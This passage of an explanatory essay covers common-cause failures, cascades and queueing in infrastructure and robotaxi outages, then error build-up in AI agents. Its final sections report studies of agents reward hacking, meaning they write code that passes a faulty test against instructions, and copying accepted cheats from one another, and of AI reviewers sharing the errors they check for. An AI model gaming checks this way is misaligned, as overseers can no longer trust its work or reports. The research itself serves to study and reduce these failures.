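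The most specific claim, that rushed patches contributed to some of the outages, is second-hand. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, cite a Washington Sun report that bank executives and NSA officials had told lawmakers this. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, also writes that they "reportedly" said it. None of these reports identifies a patch that caused a particular outage.

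The evidence suggests that something other than patching caused the air traffic stoppage. L3Harris was there to replace a copper line that the telecommunications provider would no longer support, and no official has connected the work with a flaw that AI discovered. Patching is a plausible cause of some of the other outages, because it would explain their timing and why the companies mentioned updates. But large companies often have outages, and journalists are more likely to report the smaller ones and list them together when an air traffic stoppage is already in the news.

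## How likely are several failures to happen together?

Outages can cluster by chance, although many people suspected a shared cause when several came close together in November 2026. Suppose large organisations together have an average of one serious outage a week (an invented number), and that the outages are unrelated. A week with five or more would come about once in five years. If the average were two a week, such a week would come every four or five months. To judge whether a cluster needs a special explanation, we therefore need to know how often failures happen and whether they are independent.

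### Long tasks and multiple safeguards

Some tasks fail if any one step fails. Suppose each step works with probability *p*, and a failure in one step doesn't change the chance of failure in the others. The chance that the first two steps both work is *p* × *p*, and the chance that all *n* steps work is *p*^*n*. If each step works 99 percent of the time, the chance that the whole task succeeds is about 50 percent for 69 steps and 37 percent for 100.

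This assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. If a worker fixes nine out of ten errors before moving on, each step works 99.9 percent of the time, and the whole task succeeds 90 percent of the time. A modest ability to recover can therefore help as much as a large improvement in accuracy.

With safeguards, multiplication lowers the risk, because harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose the imaginary town has four pumps, any one of which can keep a road tunnel dry, and each pump fails to start once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 times, or once in 100 million, which makes defence in depth look extremely safe.

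### What if the safeguards share a weakness?

The town's four pumps are unlikely to be fully independent. A single cause could make them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, the same mechanic may have fitted the wrong fuse in all four, or they may all draw power from one cable that runs through the tunnel.

Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, the most basic model of its kind according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a PTC software manual. It divides each part's failures into those that affect only that part and those that affect every part at once. Beta is the fraction that affect every part. If beta is 5 percent, the chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The chance that all four pumps fail separately is less than 1 in 100 million, so we can ignore it. The tunnel floods about 50,000 times more often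 than we calculated by simple multiplication.

| Pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

A second pump helps a great deal, a third helps a little, and a fourth is almost a waste of money. The town would do better to reduce beta, the fraction of failures that the pumps share. Cutting it from 5 percent to 1 percent would make a flood a fifth as likely, without another pump.

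The 5 percent is only an example. The nuclear industry has studied the question longest. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline to an American reactor safety study of 1975. That year, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. In a lecture on the subject, Zio (2025) cites the fire as a common-cause failure and warns that leaving such failures out leads to "gross underestimation of risk".

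Using different kinds of equipment makes it less likely that everything fails together, but may not prevent it. A handbook by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, mentions a 1998 case at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. Some pumps had electric motors and others had steam turbines, so that losing one source of power would not stop them all. But both kinds used packing to seal the pump's shaft, and the packing failed in both.

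Shared causes of failure make a task more likely to succeed when every step has to work. If 100 steps that each work 99 percent of the time all failed on the same occasions, the task would succeed 99 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if they failed independently. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence will be too pessimistic about a long task and far too optimistic about a set of safeguards.

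### Failures that cause more failures

In a cascade, each failure makes the next more likely, so the failures need no shared cause. Zio gives the example of the blackout of 14 August 2003 in the northeastern United States and Canada. Alarm software had failed in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not realise that power lines were sagging into overgrown trees and shutting down. The current from each lost line moved to other lines and overloaded them. Soon after 4 p.m. the failures began to spread faster than anyone could respond, and within minutes about 50 million people had lost power.

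The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, in which each failure directly causes *m* others on average. Let *T* be the expected total number of failures, including the first. The first failure counts as 1, and each of the *m* failures it causes starts its own cascade with an expected total of *T*, so *T* = 1 + *mT*. When *m* is below 1, this gives *T* = 1/(1 − *m*). The expected total is 2 failures when *m* is 0.5, 10 when *m* is 0.9 and 100 when *m* is 0.99. When *m* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and a cascade can continue until nothing is left to fail.

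The total is very sensitive to *m* when *m* is close to 1. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the total from 50 failures to 100, but operators would be unlikely to notice such a small change in *m*.

They would also see mostly small cascades. If the number of failures that each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual for rare events, then at *m* = 0.99 about 37 percent of cascades stop after the first failure and another 14 percent after the second. The average is still 100 failures per cascade because a few very large cascades account for most of the failures.

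Real blackouts follow a similar pattern. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) examined 15 years of North American blackouts and found that their sizes had a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. *Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) used a longer record and found strong statistical support for the same pattern. It also found that large blackouts had not become less frequent over time.

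In both studies, the sizes of the largest blackouts roughly followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size made blackouts rarer by about the same factor. If that factor were ten, there would be one blackout affecting a million people for every ten affecting 100,000, and the rare large blackouts would do as much total damage as the common small ones.

Averages are unreliable when the tail is this heavy. Suppose a region has 99 blackouts that each affect 1,000 customers, then one that affects 10 million. The average is 1,000 customers over the first 99 blackouts and about 101,000 over all 100. The earlier figure was calculated correctly but was wrong by a factor of a hundred. This can't happen with people's heights, because no adult is a thousand times as tall as another.

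A branching process can describe how many lines a cascade disables, as *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* (2014) notes, but it does not include the physical reasons why one line fails after another. An engineer also can't work out *m* just by counting each line's neighbours. According to *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015), outages spread in a pattern that differs from the map of the grid, so the next line to fail may be far from the last. Even so, *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) makes a fair case that an approximate model is better than ignoring cascades.

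### A thousand drivers and a thousand machines

Suppose each of a thousand drivers makes a serious error on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. Together they average 10 errors a day. They make between 4 and 16 errors on about 96 percent of days, and a day with 30 errors happens less than once in 10,000 years.

If a thousand identical machines replace the drivers and all fail together on 0.2 percent of days, the average is 2 failures a day, a fifth of the drivers' average. Nothing goes wrong on 499 days out of 500, but on the remaining day all thousand machines fail.

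As with the 500 buses, the average has improved but the worst day is worse. Whether the town is better off depends on how the harm adds up. If each failure only dents a bumper, the town is better off with the machines. But suppose each failure leaves a vehicle blocking the road, and the town can tow 50 vehicles a day. The tow trucks can always keep up with the drivers' errors, but on the machines' bad day, 950 vehicles remain in the road after the trucks have towed all they can.

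A year-long trial could easily miss the problem, because there is a 48 percent chance that the machines would run all year without a failure (0.998^365). The trial would give the town only 365 days of evidence about a fault that affects every machine at once, though the town might count 365,000, one for each machine on each day. The same limit applies to Waymo's crash record.

In practice, both drivers and machines have some failures that happen together and some that happen separately. Drivers' errors come in clusters in fog, on icy roads and on New Year's Eve. Machines also have separate failures, such as punctures, and a shared fault may affect only some of them.

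That may have happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stop in the road. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the stoppages began at 8:57 p.m. and that the local fleet had over 1,000 cars. A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). If the number was close to 100, the fault stopped about a tenth of the fleet, and the assumption that all the machines fail together is too pessimistic. But the share of cars in use that stopped may have been higher, because 100 was a minimum and some of the other cars may have been parked.

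*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, attributes the stoppage of Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan to a lost connection with the company's central computers, which made the cars stop where they were. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Stopping is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, but on Wuhan's ring roads it led to several rear-end collisions and left some passengers stuck for almost two hours.

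China suspended new permits for self-driving cars a few weeks later, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). A hundred separate breakdowns over several months would probably not have caused such a strong reaction.

### The San Francisco blackout

Machines can also fail together when none of them is broken. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, though, a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer.

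The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the requests for confirmation backed up, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a more detailed account. Some signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic, and over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself.

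Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, also wrote that over 1,500 had stalled. There were 829 cars in the area, and they stopped about twice each on average.

### Why did the trouble start so late?

A simple queue can explain why the cars managed for hours and then got stuck. The numbers in this example are invented, because Waymo has not published the real ones. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies a senator questioned would say how often their remote staff step in. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars.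 The ratio on the night of the blackout may have differed.

Suppose ten workers each take about a minute to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 10 a minute. With 5 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. With 9 a minute, the average wait is about 40 seconds, and with 9.9 it eventually reaches nearly ten minutes. Waits grow this long because requests arrive unevenly, and workers who are almost always busy have little spare time to catch up after a rush.

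The queue keeps growing when requests exceed 10 a minute. At 12 a minute it grows by 2 cars a minute, so after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 11 minutes. If requests then fall to 6 a minute, the workers still need almost half an hour to clear the backlog. A rise from 9 requests a minute to 12 blocks junctions across the city, even though a larger rise from 5 to 9 does little harm.

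The backlog may explain why San Francisco received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 incidents from 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. The timing could also have other explanations, since cars returning to their depots still had to cross dark junctions and some residents may have reported problems long after they started.

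A queue can also turn into a cascade, because a car waiting at a junction may block the cars behind it, which then request help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and speculated that a poor system for handling requests could cause "spiraling delays". In the invented example, if each request leads to 0.2 more on average, the 12 requests a minute become 12/(1 − 0.2) = 15, and the queue grows by 5 cars a minute instead of 2.

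The blackout weakened the safeguards against stuck cars at the same time. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 percent more. Dispatchers could call a Waymo hotline when a car was in the way. They called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo later told the city's supervisors that the same surge in requests that kept its cars waiting had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

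A stopped Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move another Waymo out of their way. Waymo says the requests began to pile up well after that, though one car is not much evidence against the company's account.

Experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile phone connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's explanation is more detailed and fits the timing, but it comes from the company, which did not tell the supervisors how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for its fleet. Human drivers were stuck in the traffic too, but they made their own decisions at each dark signal, so they did not all depend on the same group of workers.

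### Where these models mislead

The formulas above are easy to use, but their inputs are often guesses. A task of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time if each step works 99 percent of the time, and 61 percent if each step works 99.5 percent of the time. Few organisations know their error rates precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

Shared failures are even harder to measure because they are rare. The NRC's database contains 341 common-cause events at US reactors from 1989 to 2021, and analysts have to divide them among many kinds of pump, valve and generator. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) found no common-cause failures from 2006 to 2020 for one kind of steam-driven pump. Only five reactors had enough of these pumps for a shared failure to be possible. The paper's estimate for those pumps therefore comes almost entirely from data on other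 equipment. The NRC also warns that a design fault that has rarely occurred could look unimportant in the data even if it would be very likely to disable several parts at once.

Analysts also leave out some failures they know are possible. The NRC's standard models mostly cover shared failures among similar parts of one system. They don't cover a faulty type of valve used in several systems, partly because the calculations would become impractically large. The NRC acknowledges that this makes the models less cautious than they should be.

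Other failures are missing because nobody thought of them. After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars information about which areas have lost power, so that they request fewer confirmations, and set up an alert for a sudden rise in requests. These changes should help in the next blackout. But on 18 November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again, this time because several cars had got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

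We should distrust extremely small probabilities. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that a calculated risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose engineers calculate a 1 in 100 million chance that four safeguards will all fail together, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have overlooked a shared weakness that would disable all four 1 time in 100. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the calculated figure, and rechecking the multiplication would not reduce it.

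People also change their behaviour in ways that a fixed probability can't capture, often for the better. During the San Francisco blackout, police directed traffic by hand, officials advised residents to stay at home, and the mayor rang Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road. The simple queue leaves out these responses, so in it the requests would have kept coming.

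But people may also relax when they know a safeguard exists. If two inspectors each miss one crack in ten, together they should miss one in a hundred. Each may look less carefully, though, if they know the other will check the same axle. If each then misses three in ten, together they miss nine in a hundred, almost as many as the ten that one careful inspector would miss alone.

Something similar can happen to an entire power grid. *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* describes an earlier simulation, OPA, in which demand for electricity keeps growing and engineers strengthen the grid in response to failures. During a period without blackouts, rising demand uses up the spare capacity and each failure becomes more likely to cause another, so *m* rises. After a large blackout, engineers add capacity and *m* falls again. An estimate of *m* from ten quiet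 years may therefore already be too low when someone uses it.

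## How do errors build up and spread among AI agents?

Researchers can estimate how often AI agents fail by giving many copies of a model the same task and counting the failures, though they can't rerun the San Francisco blackout to find out how often the cars get stuck. They can also connect hundreds of agents, plant one bad piece of work and see how far it spreads.

### Does AI meet Perrow's two conditions?

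Charles Perrow expected normal accidents only in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018), Matthijs Maas argued that AI would often be both. Even a program built for one narrow job may run in a network of other programs, where people can't see why it acts as it does and a fault can spread before anyone detects it. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy thought a normal accident involving AI was only a matter of time, but they described the AI of that year as loosely coupled because few systems combined several models.

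AI already meets the condition of complexity. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, so engineers cannot work out from its code how it will respond to a new input. When one model's output becomes another's input, engineers have to predict how both models will behave and how they will interact.

The coupling has changed more. In 2023 a person usually read a chatbot's answer before it had any effect. By late 2026, teams of agents were building on one another's work, sometimes with only an automatic check in between. Agents also leave people less time to intervene. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. That probably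 buys more work than they could read.

Companies still have some choice over how tightly coupled their agents are, though. They can usually pause an agent, or hold its work until somebody has looked at it, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not pause the reactor. An agent that drafts reports for a human editor is loosely coupled, like the universities on Perrow's chart. A team of agents whose work goes straight into a running service is more tightly coupled, and so closer to a chemical plant.

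### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, which METR estimates by fitting a curve to the agent's results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with answers that can be checked.

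An agent that completes a task half the time is of limited use if failure is dangerous. We can estimate the horizon at higher reliability by assuming that the agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every hour of work, with hours measured by how long a skilled person would take. The formula *p*^*n* then applies, with hours as the steps. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), and the longest task the agent can complete with probability *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*). A horizon of 27 hours corresponds to a 2.5 percent chance of failure in each hour.

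| Required success rate | Longest task at a constant failure rate | Longest task if the agent also corrected nine in ten of its fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 270 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 87 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 41 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 3.9 hours |

As the required success rate rises, measured horizons shrink faster than they would under a constant failure rate. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR found a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A constant failure rate would have given an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR first estimated a 50 percent horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about one hour, compared with 4 hours 40 minutes under a constant rate. If the newest models follow the same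 pattern, their 80 percent horizon is between two and five hours, instead of the 8.7 hours a constant rate would give.

This is probably because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had come from random slips at a constant rate, it would have had mixed results on nearly all the tasks. Many failures therefore seem to come from tasks the agent can't do, and fewer from errors that build up over time.

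This makes copies of an agent less useful as safeguards for one another. Suppose six copies of GPT-5 attempt tasks in that range, and each copy succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. All six would fail on about a third of the tasks, because they share the same weaknesses, like the town's four pumps. If their failures were independent, all six would fail on only one task in 64.

All these horizons are rough. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistical method lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the growth rate hardly changed, but that a systematic error in the human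 completion times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 99 percent horizon of 23 minutes in the table is only a calculation, because METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. The research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of the time would take a person two to four hours, so the agents' 50 percent horizon on that work is probably closer to 3 hours than to 27. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80 percent success, horizons based on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam inferred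 the METR horizons from a general index of AI capability, and because people at work sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. But a gap also appears in other tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Agents that catch their own mistakes

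Measured horizons already include some self-correction. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, in which each repair reveals another problem, and an agent that never noticed its mistakes would not get far. Assuming a constant failure rate, if agents corrected nine in ten of the errors that now ruin their work, that rate would fall to a tenth and every horizon would become ten times as long, as in the last column of the table. Horizons could therefore grow quickly even if agents kept making mistakes as often as they do now.

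An agent can correct a mistake only if something reveals it. A programmer's tests do this many times an hour. But if the town asks an agent for a winter timetable and the agent misreads the date on which winter service begins, it can check every departure against the wrong date and find no errors. Models also do worse at tasks that need judgement, where there is no simple test to pass. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

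### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Two models can be wrong equally often and still pose very different risks. Suppose a bus needs 10 minutes to cross a town. One model always answers 14 minutes, and another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both are always off by 4 minutes, so both have an average squared error of 16. The first model's error is all bias, because its average answer is 4 minutes too high, while the second's is all variance, because its average answer is right but its answers scatter around that average. A third model that answers 12 and 16 equally often has an average squared error of 20, of which 16 comes from bias, because its average is 4 minutes too high, and 4 comes from variance, because each answer is 2 minutes from that average.

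In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by acting erratically, which would appear as variance. They wrote total error as bias² + variance and called variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.2 for the third.

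For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split that works with probabilities. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the average distance between that average and the model's individual answers. Two other versions of the split gave similar results.

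The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The questions came from GPQA (hard science problems), MMLU (general knowledge), and a collection of questions about AI safety. The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times. The models also repaired real software in the SWE-bench benchmark, and the researchers recorded which tests each repair passed.

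In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors also became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they stayed as inconsistent as before or became more so, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models got larger, which suggests that they learned what to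 aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, AI models, organisations and well-known humans by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent by the second. The survey is evidence about what people think, and much weaker evidence about AI.

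Averaging *E* answers from o4-mini cut variance to about 1/*E* of its original value and left bias unchanged, so the remaining errors were more consistent. The researchers point out that an agent often can't use this method in the world, where it may be impossible to undo an action and try again.

Repeated errors deserve attention even if they are a minority, because averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose variance accounts for 90 percent of a model's error and bias for 10 percent. Averaging 32 answers leaves less than 3 of the 90 points of variance but all 10 points of bias, so nearly four-fifths of the remaining error is bias. The same thing happens when an organisation relies on thousands of copies of a model, because scattered errors affect different copies at different times, while a repeated error is a common-cause failure that can affect many copies at once.

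### Do these failures resemble industrial accidents?

Hägele and colleagues concluded in their summary that "future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents" than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worried that developers could train an AI on a badly chosen goal, which it would then consistently pursue.

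Critics accept the finding about long reasoning more readily than the forecast. Their basic objection is that the measure is a ratio, so it describes the mix of errors and not the amount. A model with almost no errors can score as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors are scattered, while a broken model that answers "B" to every question scores as perfectly coherent. The ratio can't show whether a powerful AI would be dangerous, because that depends on what the AI does.

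The measure also compares separate attempts, so it doesn't show whether a model behaves consistently within one attempt. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably and plays differently each night, but is always trying to win. Similarly, an AI agent could persistently follow one harmful plan on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. It would look incoherent across the two days but could still cause harm on each.

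If a test gives an AI with a stable wrong goal a reason to show that goal, the AI should keep producing similar bad outcomes, which the method would count as bias. But on a science question, a model with a hidden goal has every reason to answer correctly. None of the experiments included a model like this, so they could not show whether such models would be rare.

The critics also object to the claim that larger models are more incoherent. Larger models made more consistent errors in several experiments, so the original emphasis on this claim was too strong. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The models they tested date from the summer of 2025 or earlier, and agents can now complete far longer tasks. The trend was unclear even among those models, though scaling trends in AI do sometimes continue for a long time.

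The comparison with industrial accidents is also loose. The errors on Air France 447 were inconsistent, since other crews lost their speed readings and kept control. But MCAS pushed the nose down on every flight with the faulty sensor, and Mars Polar Lander's software would probably have shut off the engines on every descent with the same signal, so by this measure both failures were mostly bias. Many of the worst industrial accidents came from machines that did the same wrong thing every time, so finding that AI's errors are inconsistent is not by itself a reason to expect accidents of that kind.

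The paper gives good evidence that 2025 models failed less predictably on longer tasks. An engineer who tests an agent ten times on a long task may not see the failure that occurs on the eleventh. The forecast about much more capable AI has far weaker support.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A company could try to avoid repeated errors by using models from different developers, as a power station might combine electric and steam-driven pumps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether different models make different errors, using more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the three wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time.

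Models from the same developer shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when they came from different developers and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for agreement expected by chance. They also found that models gave higher marks to answers from similar models. An AI reviewer may therefore appear to be an independent check while missing the errors it would have made itself.

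Some of this overlap in errors may be harmless. As models improve, more of the questions they still get wrong have ambiguous wording or a mistake in the answer key, and two good models should agree on those. Even so, a hospital that asks a second model to check the first should not multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent.

### What goes wrong in teams

Teams of agents also fail because of how they are set up and work together, not just because of a single wrong answer. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some came from the system's design, such as unclear instructions about who should do what. Others came from misunderstandings between agents, such as one withholding information that another needed, and from poor checking of the finished work.

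These problems are familiar from human organisations, and the design faults are what Reason called latent failures. The systems ran on older models that lost track of instructions more often than current ones do. Better models may have removed some of the misunderstandings, but they would not automatically fix a design in which no agent is assigned to check the result.

More recent experiments show how one agent's misconduct can spread to others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Vaid ran 17 experiments and registered the plans in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked, and about four-fifths of them used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

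Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

In Vaid's experiment, only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. In the first round the record was empty, but 33 percent still cheated. Most of the difference came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated,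 compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence. This is a small example of Perrow's interactive complexity, because a designer could easily add such a sentence thinking it was a harmless explanation.

Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats for three OpenAI models.

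| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% cheated | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% cheated | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so this kind of spread isn't inevitable. But Vaid also mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A company therefore can't assume that one developer's models will never copy cheats.

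### Why did the agents copy?

The agents' cheating is a violation in Reason's terms because they broke an explicit rule. The pattern resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, with the "accepted" label serving as the sign of success that a shuttle's safe return did. In both cases, the feedback came from a process that could not detect the problem.

Vaid tested how much the label mattered by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the label included a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so nearly all appeared in the record as rejected. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one (34 percent) cheated. Agents seem to treat the label partly as permission, but the cheat also shows them a method that works, which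 none of the honest code did.

The reviewer was the same model as the workers, so its success is surprising if models tend to miss their own kinds of error. But this cheat was easy to recognise, and the model could often identify it as against the rules. A reviewer would probably be worse at catching an unintentional mistake that it would also make.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82 percent did if it was labelled "accepted". When nothing was labelled and one agent had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated if there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

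### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled work from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to do either.

On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, 11 percent of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12 percent cheated in that later round. Over the whole experiment, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

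Most of the early cheating can't have been copied from the planted cheater. It had six neighbours, so at most 3 percent of the free agents could have seen its work before the first 11 percent cheated. A likely cause is that the honest code visibly kept failing. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. The rise from 11 to 30 percent is better evidence of spread than the final figure alone.

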